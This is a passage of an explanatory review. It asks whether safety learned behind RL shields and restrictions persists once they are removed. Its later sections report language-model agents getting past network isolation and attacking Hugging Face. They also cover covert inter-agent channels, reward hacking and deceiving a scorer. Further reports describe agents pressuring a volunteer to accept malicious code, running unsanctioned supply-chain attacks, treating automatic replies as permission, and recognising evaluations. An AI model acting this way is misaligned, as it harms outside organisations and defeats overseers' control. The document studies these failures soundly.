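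The *Pong* agent that kept its blocker provides better evidence about the policy. Saunders and colleagues counted how often it still attempted a catastrophe after mastering the game. They tested it with learning on and off, and with the agent either sampling actions from its policy as usual or always taking the most probable one.

| Choice of action | Learning | Attempted catastrophes per game | Standard error |
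|---|---|---|---|
| Random | On | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| Most probable | On | 0.079 | 0.017 |
| Random | Off | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Most probable | Off | 0 | 0 |

With learning off, the agent attempted few catastrophes or none, so training behind a shield with a penalty had taught it to avoid the bottom of the screen. The attempts came back when learning was on. Always taking the most probable action then led to more attempts, perhaps because once the forbidden action becomes the most probable, the agent tries it every time. Saunders and colleagues conclude that catastrophic forgetting caused the relapses.

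They also tracked the probability the policy assigned to a catastrophic action. Long after the agent had mastered *Pong*, this probability still varied between one in a billion and 0.3. The result of a removal test could therefore depend on when the experimenter froze the policy. Testing several copies saved late in training would show how much the result varies.

Saunders and colleagues count each attempt made with the blocker on as a catastrophe the agent would have caused without it. This is reasonable for the first mistake but less so afterwards, because without the blocker the paddle would then be in a part of the screen where the agent had almost no practice, like the shielded snakes after one bad turn, and it might stay there for some time.

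In *Road Runner*, an early version of the blocker failed to recognise some deaths that happened to earn extra reward. Late in training, the agent's death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. Retraining the blocker on corrected data cut the rate by a factor of 20. The agent had received penalties only for the deaths the blocker recognised, and it had not learned from them to avoid dying in general.

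A shield takes longer to build once the policy has learned to avoid catastrophes, because the policy rarely attempts them. To train the *Pong* blocker, a person needed to see about 120 attempted catastrophes, spending 0.8 seconds on each observation. With one attempt in every 166 observations, this took about four hours. At the trained agent's rate of one in 100,000, it would have taken about 110 days.

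Saunders and colleagues kept the blocker on permanently because the agent forgot what it had learned. Later work on human-supervised robots has automated more of the supervision but has not removed it. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a learned agent decides when to intervene, what to do and when to hand back control, but a human can still take over for safety.

### Learning one task after another

Forgetting becomes more likely when the task changes. Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2025), in *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods for Control of Nonlinear Systems*, studied two simulated robots that lose legs and later get them back. Each robot earns reward for running but incurs a penalty for exceeding a fixed speed limit. They chose drastic damage because a single policy could handle every version when they changed only the robot's mass or the friction.

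In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026), Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues compared more algorithms and added a robot arm. The arm learns to close a tap, push a button and close a drawer, then repeats all three tasks. A coffee mug always stands between the arm and its goal, and tipping the mug incurs a cost.

No shield blocks any action in these experiments. Two of the algorithms in the table below use constrained optimisation. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) restricts each update so that the expected cost stays within a limit, while CPPO-PID adjusts the weight on the cost as training proceeds. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is a method against forgetting. After each task, it estimates how important each of the network's weights $\theta_i$ was, and then adds a penalty

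$$\sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2} F_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$$

for moving the weights away from their old values $\theta_i^*$, where $F_i$ is the importance. "Safe EWC" also subtracts five times the safety cost from the reward. The figures are averages over five training runs and all tasks. The costs are totals for training on a task, averaged over the visits to it, and the cheetah and ant are the two running robots.

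| Algorithm | Cheetah reward | Cheetah cost | Ant reward | Ant cost | Arm success | Arm cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 7,368 | 3,282 | 9,181 | 89% | 112,210 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 6,423 | 3,645 | 11,062 | 88% | 130,253 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 496 | 2,709 | 886 | 85% | 68,818 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 577 | 2,689 | 801 | 1% | 18,057 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 393 | 2,690 | 312 | 14% | 25,014 |

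On the running robots, the three methods that account for cost reduced it by a factor of at least ten and earned 17 to 28 per cent less reward than PPO. Reducing cost was much harder on the arm. CPO kept most of its success but still incurred more than half of PPO's cost. The other two methods lowered the cost mainly by failing at the task, since an arm that rarely reaches the button has fewer chances to knock over the mug. The arm's costs also varied widely, and PPO's had a standard deviation more than twice the average.

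Violations just after a task change are the best evidence of whether an agent retains its avoidance. The totals above don't show this, and Coursey and colleagues' forgetting scores measure only lost reward on the running robots and lost success on the arm. When the arm first moved from the tap to the button, CPO's violations rose sharply, although the mug was just as fragile as before. They rose sharply again when the button task returned. Coursey and colleagues take this to mean that CPO forgets its safety constraint.

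The first rise may have occurred because CPO had never had to protect the mug while pushing a button, and its avoidance didn't carry over to the new movement. The second rise is better evidence of forgetting, because by then CPO had already trained on that task with the mug in the way. Safe EWC showed no such rises, but its success rate was 14 per cent, so it may have learned little that it could forget. Its results on the cheetah in the 2025 study are more encouraging, because by the fourth visit to the undamaged robot it broke the speed limit less than CPO did.

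Coursey and colleagues also let the network change the weights associated with high costs more freely, hoping it would forget unsafe behaviour first. This only slightly reduced the cheetah's cost, to 6,294, and didn't reduce the ant's. When they moved Safe EWC's cost penalty from the reward into the training loss, the cheetah's cost went back up to 6,423. They suggest that the penalty was too weak. However, every figure they report for this version is identical to that for PPO with EWC, so the penalty probably had no effect, because a recorded cost is a constant and adding a constant to a loss doesn't change its gradient.

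In all of these comparisons, the methods that account for cost did so throughout training. Coursey and colleagues didn't test what happens to a cautious policy when it continues training without the cost term, which would be the closest equivalent to removing a shield.

### When the shield's model stops fitting

A change of environment can make the shield, the policy or both fail. In *Fear Field*, Odriozola-Olalde, Arana-Arexolaleiba and colleagues (2023) tested how well a shield protects a robot when its model suddenly stops matching the environment. The robot uses Q-learning with a table of values to cross a 10 × 10 grid with 16 holes. The shield predicts the robot's next square with a small neural network and blocks the move if that square is a hole. After 350 episodes, the ground becomes slippery and every move carries the robot one square further. Later the ground returns to normal.

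While the shield's model was accurate, the shield prevented every fall, and the robot learned its route almost five times faster than a robot without a shield. Just after the ground changed, the robot began falling into holes. Suppose it is two squares from a hole and proposes to move towards the hole. The model predicts that the robot will stop at the edge, so the shield allows the move and the robot slides in. The falls continued until the shield had collected enough data to retrain its model.

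Fear Field makes the shield more cautious whenever its predictions are wrong. It measures the distance between the predicted and actual squares and treats every square within that distance of a hole as unsafe. On slippery ground the error is one square, so the shield still predicts that the robot will stop at the edge of the hole, but it blocks the move because the edge now counts as unsafe.

The table gives the average share of unsafe states in 50 trials of up to 700 episodes.

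| Agent | Unsafe states |
|---|---|
| Q-learning, no shield | 0.772% |
| Q-learning with shield | 0.0156% |
| Q-learning with shield and Fear Field | 0.0018% |

The ordinary shield was about 50 times better than no shield, and Fear Field was almost nine times better than the ordinary shield. But these averages include hundreds of episodes in which the ordinary shield's model was correct, so they understate how badly it did just after the change. Fear Field avoided all unsafe states in 60 per cent of the trials, but its caution made the agent slower to find a new route. In 2 of the 50 trials, the agent never settled on a route after the ground returned to normal.

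The policy didn't make up for the shield's error. It had learned which moves were good on normal ground, but its table of values gave it no way to infer what the same moves would do on ice. The agent trained without a shield had experienced real falls, but it also fell when the ground changed, because an agent can know that holes are bad and still misjudge where its next step will land. Odriozola-Olalde and colleagues never switched the shield off, and all three agents kept learning, so the experiment can't distinguish between what the policies had already learned and how fast they adapted.

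A shield can also keep working in a changed environment while the agent does worse at its task. Odriozola-Olalde and colleagues describe an experiment by Bastani in which a shield that plans ahead kept protecting a cart and pole over longer runs than before, but the reward fell significantly.

### Learned shields with new agents and new layouts

A learned shield has to generalise to new agents and to new surroundings. Saunders and colleagues tested the first by applying the *Pong* blocker, which had learned from one agent's mistakes, to agents with other designs, including one that had previously earned reward for causing the catastrophe. All the agents still mastered the game, and the blocker stopped every catastrophe, so even the agent previously rewarded for catastrophe had a safe record despite its unsafe policy.

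In latent shielding, the method in *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*, the agent learns the shield's model of the world from its own experience. Before each action, the shield simulates futures in this model and replaces the action if too many of them end badly. The shield is active during both training and deployment, so the test results below describe the agent and its shield together.

The agents moved through a grid of coloured squares, collecting targets and avoiding red squares. In one version the grid was always the same, and in the other a program generated the layouts. Bounded prescience shielding is an older method that looks ahead in the real simulator instead of a learned model. The table gives averages over five trained agents, and each episode lasted 500 steps.

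| Agent | Reward, fixed grid | Violations, fixed grid | Reward, generated grids | Violations, generated grids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent shield | 15,067 | 0.30 | 8,084 | 4.5 |
| No shield | 13,148 | 2.25 | 6,825 | 33.7 |
| Bounded prescience shield | 12,468 | 0 | 1,938 | 0 |
| CPO, no shield | −2,925 | 13.4 | −1,588 | 19.6 |

The latent shield cut violations by a factor of 7.5 in both the fixed and generated grids, but with or without it, violations were 15 times as frequent in the generated grids as in the fixed one. With the shield that used the real simulator, there were no violations in either setting, because its model was always right. The low reward with this shield in generated grids shows that a perfect shield doesn't ensure a capable policy. The CPO results provide little evidence of how well constrained optimisation works in new layouts, because CPO failed to learn the task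 even in the fixed grid.

These results don't test transfer to an unfamiliar environment, because the agents in the generated grids had also trained in generated grids, and the paper doesn't specify whether the test layouts were new. The paper also didn't test the shielded agents with the shield off, so the drop from 33.7 violations to 4.5 can't be attributed to the policy.

One comparison in the paper suggests that a perfect shield may leave gaps in what an agent learns about its world. Each agent learned a model of its world, and the researchers had the models predict a sequence of ten frames. The agent with the perfect shield made worse predictions than the agent with the latent shield. One explanation they suggest is that it had never entered a red square and so had trouble representing one. They judged the predictions by eye on a single sequence, so this is weak evidence.

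### Carrying a safety estimate to a new task

In *Learning to be Safe* (2020), Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues proposed learning about danger once, somewhere that accidents are tolerable, and reusing the result. The agent first practises in a simulator or another forgiving setting. There it trains a safety critic, a network that estimates the discounted probability of a future failure after taking action $a$ in state $s$:

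$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a)=I(s)+(1-I(s))\,\gamma_{\text{safe}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\big].$$

Here $I(s)$ is 1 if the agent has already failed, for example by falling over or dropping an object, and 0 otherwise. While the agent trains on a new task, the critic acts as a learned shield by masking every action whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold.

The critic needs examples of failure, but failures from a reckless early policy can make it misjudge safe actions. Suppose a robot takes a careful step and then falls because its next actions are almost random. A critic trained on this data will rate the careful step as dangerous. Srinivasan and colleagues avoid this by training the critic on data from a policy that the critic already restricts, so that careful steps are followed by more careful steps.

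"Learning to Be Safe: Deep RL with a Safety Critic" tests its method in simulation on navigation, a walking four-legged robot and a five-fingered hand manipulating objects. It reports substantially fewer falls, drops and other failures on new tasks than with earlier methods, and faster and more stable learning. However, training on the new task starts with both the pre-trained policy and the critic, which continues to block risky actions. The reduction in failures therefore isn't evidence that the policy would avoid them without the critic.

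The new task may have different rewards, starting states and dynamics, but failure must be defined the same way as before. The critic also estimates risk from the dynamics of the practice environment. If the new robot is heavier or the floor is more slippery, an estimate that was accurate there may be too low, and the shield will let through actions it should block, as in the Fear Field experiment.

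### New tasks without a shield

Policies trained by constrained optimisation have no shield to carry over to a new task, but in most recent work the agent can adapt during the test, so it is hard to tell how much of its safety came from earlier training.

*Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (2026) trains an agent on a family of grid worlds with different amounts of random movement, then has it learn a new member of the family without breaking a cost limit. In the tests, the agent stayed within the limit and lost roughly half as much reward while learning as the best alternative. But all three alternatives also stayed within the limit, and two of them had no earlier training. Earlier training thus helped the agent earn reward sooner, but something other than transfer could explain its safety.

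*Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses an agent that adapts without changing its network's weights. The network receives a record of earlier episodes as part of its input and adjusts its behaviour accordingly. In one test, simulated robots had to obey speed settings withheld from training, but these lay within the range of the training settings, so the test required only interpolation. A harder test used structurally new navigation tasks, and the paper reports that the agent could adapt its behaviour to different limits on cost. However, the agent learns to avoid obstacles in a new layout partly by colliding with them. Its training gives it a useful way to learn from accidents, which is different from avoiding them on the first attempt.

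None of these studies trains a policy behind a shield, freezes it, and runs it without the shield in an environment unlike its training environment. Yang and colleagues' humanoid comes closest, since it moved from simulation to a real robot with no shield running, but its training had prepared it for the same kinds of hazard. The first slippery episodes in the Fear Field experiment resemble such a test, but the shield was still on, with a faulty model, and the policy was still learning. The snake and spacecraft experiments already compared policies with the shield on and off, so the researchers could run a proper test with little extra work by repeating the comparison in a new maze or with a heavier craft.

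## Language-model agents: training studies and incidents in which restrictions failed

A language-model agent works by writing text, and a surrounding program carries out part of that text as commands, such as running code or opening a web page. The model is the policy, and each command it writes is a proposed action. Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for completing tasks, and restrict what the commands can do. The question about the snakes and drones therefore applies here too, but there is much less controlled evidence. No published experiment seems to have trained language-model agents behind a restriction and then tested the frozen model without it. Most of the evidence comes from 2026, when agents under test repeatedly attacked computer systems that nobody had authorised them to touch.

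### Restrictions that resemble a shield

The closest counterpart to a shield is a program that checks each command before it runs. *ShieldAgent* (2025) uses a second agent to check the proposed action, the current observation and the history against stored safety rules. The second agent returns a verdict, a list of any broken rules and an explanation. OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, has an "auto-review" mode in which another model examines commands that need special permission, then blocks the risky ones or asks the user to confirm them. This is post-shielding, but without a proof of safety like the one for the water tank. When OpenAI tried auto-review on records of a July 2026 break-in by its own agents, it flagged most but not all of the dangerous actions.

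Tool permissions work more like action masking, because the agent can't use a tool that the developer has left out. In a grid world, removing a move also removes its effect, but an agent that can write its own programs may be able to produce a missing tool's effect in many other ways.

Network isolation lets the agent run any command but blocks its attempts to reach the internet, without evaluating individual actions. The agent sees these attempts fail and can try something else. Unlike the tank's shield, a network barrier is usually built without an exhaustive search, so it covers only the routes its designers thought of.

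OpenAI uses classifiers, programs that label text as harmful or harmless, to stop dangerous cybersecurity requests before they reach the model. Testers with special access can have the classifiers switched off.

Unlike all of these, training a model to refuse changes the policy. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra, the company trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. If someone switches off the classifiers, the model keeps any tendency to refuse that it learned in training.

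System prompts, the standing instructions a developer puts before each task, are harder to classify because they change the input to the policy without blocking any action. After the July break-in, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model had the prompt and surrounding software that OpenAI gives to customers, instead of the lighter set-up OpenAI uses in research. A tester who removes the usual prompt along with the barriers therefore changes the policy's input as well as the limits on its actions.

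It also matters whether a restriction was present during training. OpenAI's research workloads, including training, often run without the classifiers it uses in its products. Such a classifier is a shield added to a finished agent. Switching it off shows what the model will do without it, but the model can't have learned to rely on a classifier that was absent during training. Network barriers were present during training, so they are better for studying how a restriction affects what the model learns.

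### What agents learned behind a leaky barrier

In the theory of masking, the score of a forbidden action stays near an arbitrary starting number. But before reinforcement learning, a language model has trained on a vast amount of human writing, including accounts of break-ins and of why people condemn them, so it may start with a strong tendency towards or away from an action it has never taken. OpenAI plans to make use of this by adding more material on unauthorised access and destructive actions to the first stage of training.

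The closest thing to a training study is OpenAI's review of the training runs behind the July incident. Many of the training environments blocked or limited internet access, which unintentionally made a few tasks impossible. OpenAI had too many tasks to catch every fault. In early May, an agent that needed some linked documents tried to reach them by attacking a software service it was allowed to use for other purposes. The attempt failed, but by the end of the month other agents had reached the internet through the same service.

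Some workarounds also earned reward. One agent was supposed to recreate a program by observing how a hidden copy behaved, but it gained access to the copy and submitted that. Another had to give a post a particular time, which its interface didn't allow, so it took control of its environment and changed the time. The learner reinforced both workarounds. OpenAI then searched the agents' written reasoning for similar cases and found that, over part of one training run, agents probed systems outside their tasks more and more often.

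Carr and colleagues' agents, which could lose reward when their shield didn't apply, became safer as it was phased out. OpenAI's agents, however, could gain reward by getting past their barrier. Agents trained with an imperfect barrier may therefore learn either caution or evasion, depending on how getting past it affects their reward.

The increase in probing fits this account but doesn't prove it. The model was also becoming more capable during the run, and a more capable model may find more ways out even if it doesn't look for them more often. To separate the explanations, OpenAI would need to train matched models on the same tasks with open access, with a barrier that never leaked, or with a penalty for each attempt. It would then need to freeze all of them and test them with the barrier off.

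OpenAI also found that, in rare cases during training, agents without its official collaboration tool improvised their own channels by leaving notes in shared systems. OpenAI trains its models to work together through that tool, and believes the behaviour grew out of this training, where cooperation helps. During the run it examined, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. The agents seem to have applied what they learned where communication was allowed to situations where it wasn't, which resembles the spillover in networks that use the same weights for many states.

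Researchers have also studied whether reward hacking, which is earning reward in a way the designers didn't intend, spreads to other behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, examined this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). Golechha, Black and Bloom studied it outside a company's production training in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026).

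This work bears on shields only indirectly. Suppose one model learns a shortcut, and a second model, whose designers closed or penalised that shortcut, behaves better on unrelated tasks. That would be a good reason to close shortcuts, since the second model avoided learning a bad habit. To show that it had also learned to leave shortcuts alone, the researchers would have to reopen the shortcut and see whether the model took it.

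### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, with its classifiers off to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other and from the internet, but some got past both barriers and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts on behalf of two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents took part in the attack.

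The instructions required agents to use one specified weakness in the target program, and using another method would count as failure. Wijk and colleagues concluded from the agents' written reasoning that the agents realised the attack was out of scope. Most were trying to pass tasks that couldn't be done as specified. The two investigations differ slightly on the motive. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it.

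Agents were much more likely to discuss a task with each other if no OpenAI model had ever solved it. These unsolved tasks were 198 of the 898 but made up 93 per cent of those discussed, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up. Agents allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the discussions, though most of the agents launched never did. The figures describe what the models do when they can't reach a goal by permitted means and have plenty of time to look for others, so they can't be read as a general rate of misconduct.

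Events in the week before the attack allow a rough comparison of the agents' behavior before and after a new restriction. Agents had been using an internal software service to communicate and to reach outside systems. OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July, closed the routes it knew about, and restarted the tests on 7 July. Within two days, agents had found new ways to do both. Closing the old routes apparently had not changed what the agents would try to do. Saunders and colleagues' *Road Runner* agent had similarly exploited the gaps in its blocker.

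OpenAI reports that the agents that set up the new message exchange came from a model that had trained while the earlier message board and internet access were available. Training behind a faulty barrier may have produced the behaviour, but OpenAI has no comparison model that trained without access to either, and Wijk and colleagues' agreement with the company excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a fuller inquiry should establish, among other things, whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the planned remedies would address the cause.

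About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already a public product, so the behaviour wasn't confined to one unusual model. The agents ran without OpenAI's product safeguards, so the attack can't be used to estimate how often Sol would do such things for a customer. Hundreds of agents attacked an outside company once they could reach it, so isolating them had not ensured that they would hold back when the isolation failed.

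An incident involving Anthropic's agents was closer to an accidental removal test. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that a set-up mistake left a third-party testing environment connected to the internet during Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations, and that Claude models then gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The evaluators thought the environment was isolated, and when it wasn't, the models did not hold back on their own. What this implies about the models' dispositions depends partly on whether they identified the outside systems as real. Attacking a company after identifying it as real is a different defect from misidentifying it as part of the exercise, and needs different training.

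### UK tests with the classifiers off

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident that month. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it ran seven models 122 times on simulated computer networks, where each agent had to find a protected piece of data. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had the developers' classifiers switched off. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent used several invented identities to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real harm.

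| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The nine Mythos 5 runs in the table were not independent, so the gap between Mythos 5 and Sol may be smaller than it looks. A single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort, and later agents found and used the public messages and accounts it left behind. Mythos 5 might have had far fewer such runs if AISI had removed these traces after each one.

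AISI says that no agent escaped from its test environment, because the internet access was intentional. The incident therefore shows the models' own choices more clearly than the attack on Hugging Face, where agents first had to break through a barrier. But the boundary was less clear. OpenAI points out that the task named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they couldn't, but didn't explain how they could use the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that there was no solution within the rules. AISI saw the same behaviour in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed, so the faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation.

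Less dramatic rule-breaking is common in such tests. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that AISI found every model it tested sometimes took out-of-scope or explicitly forbidden actions to complete a cybersecurity task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such actions in 12.6 per cent of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent.

In September, AISI published a related test, run entirely in simulation and again with the classifiers off. It examined whether models would carry out a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will later install. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5. When AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

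Unlike the other two models, Astra often asked for permission first. It received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Training had evidently given Astra a habit of asking, but the habit didn't reliably stop it from acting without permission.

OpenAI's own test ranked the two models in the opposite order. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra, Its Most Advanced And Aligned AI Model Yet* (2026) describes an evaluation, based on the Hugging Face incident, that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it exceeds its authorised scope. Without added safeguards, Sol did so 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did. The table lists these results beside those of a later AISI test of ability alone, in which the models had to take over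 a simulated company network with the internet off.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (AISI) | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Exceeded its authorised scope (OpenAI) | 48% | 0% |
| Took over the simulated network, as instructed (AISI) | No runs | All 11 completed runs |

The last row, from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, complicates the first because completing an attack requires both the willingness to start and the skill to finish. If Sol had started as many attacks as Astra completed but finished only 22 per cent of them, it would have scored 6.3 per cent. Skill probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since AISI also found that Astra engaged in several kinds of unsanctioned activity at a higher rate than the older models. But the ratio of 29.2 to 6.3 shouldn't be taken as a measure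 of how much less restrained Astra is.

Training aimed at a known failure could also explain why the two scope tests conflict. OpenAI built its test from an incident it had just studied in detail, and it was applying remedies for each kind of misbehaviour it had found there. AISI's test involved a different kind of attack. A model that has learned to avoid one hazard but not a similar one would do well on OpenAI's test and badly on AISI's.

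*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a LessWrong post, makes a similar argument. In OpenAI's simulation of Astra working as a programming agent, misbehaviour serious enough for users to object strongly was about half as common as with Sol, while milder misbehaviour was almost exactly as common. The post argues that this pattern is hard to explain unless OpenAI corrects tested behaviours one at a time. However, serious violations are easier for a grader to recognise, so training that penalises all misbehaviour could also reduce them first. The conflict between OpenAI's test and AISI's is better evidence for the post's argument.

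AISI regards simulation awareness as the main limitation of its September result. Transformer notes that Astra often considered that its environment might be simulated, so it might hold back in a real one. But AISI points out that models from other developers had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated shortly before taking real out-of-scope actions. An agent that restrains itself only when it believes the consequences are real could therefore still cause harm if it mistakes a real environment for a simulated one.

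None of these percentages measures the effect of training behind a restriction, because AISI had no version of Sol or Astra that had trained without network barriers. Comparing the two models doesn't isolate that effect either, because they differ in ability, training data and how OpenAI graded their behaviour. The tests are closer to running one shield-trained snake without its shield and having no unshielded snake to compare it with.

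### The shelved model and its successor

OpenAI has since treated a model's respect for its limits as a condition of release. In late September 2026, it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned update to Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company as saying the model wasn't as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what kind of work it had done. OpenAI withheld the model because of the model's own behaviour, even though an external restriction could have blocked some of the unauthorised actions.

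OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable models. By the time it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, it had resumed training with the models' internet access cut off, which is in effect a stricter shield. If the barrier holds, agents will have fewer chances to earn reward by reaching outside systems, so training should reinforce that behaviour less. But any task that still needs the internet becomes impossible, and missing access was one of the conditions under which agents had learned to probe their surroundings. Whether the change helps may depend on how well OpenAI removes impossible tasks and penalises attempts to get round the barrier.

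The published results for GPT-6.2 Astra don't settle this. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, or whether a model does what its developers intend. Those results don't separate the effect of the new network restriction from the effects of other changes in training, or show how much of the training took place after the restriction was introduced.

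OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being evaluated. This complicates removal tests in a way that the snakes and drones did not. A snake policy can't tell a test game from any other game, so its behaviour with the shield off is good evidence of what it would do whenever the shield is off. A language model that recognises a test may treat the missing restriction as part of the test. Similarly, a removal test in simulation would have found nothing wrong with Langlois and Everitt's evolution-strategy policy, which cheated only in reality.
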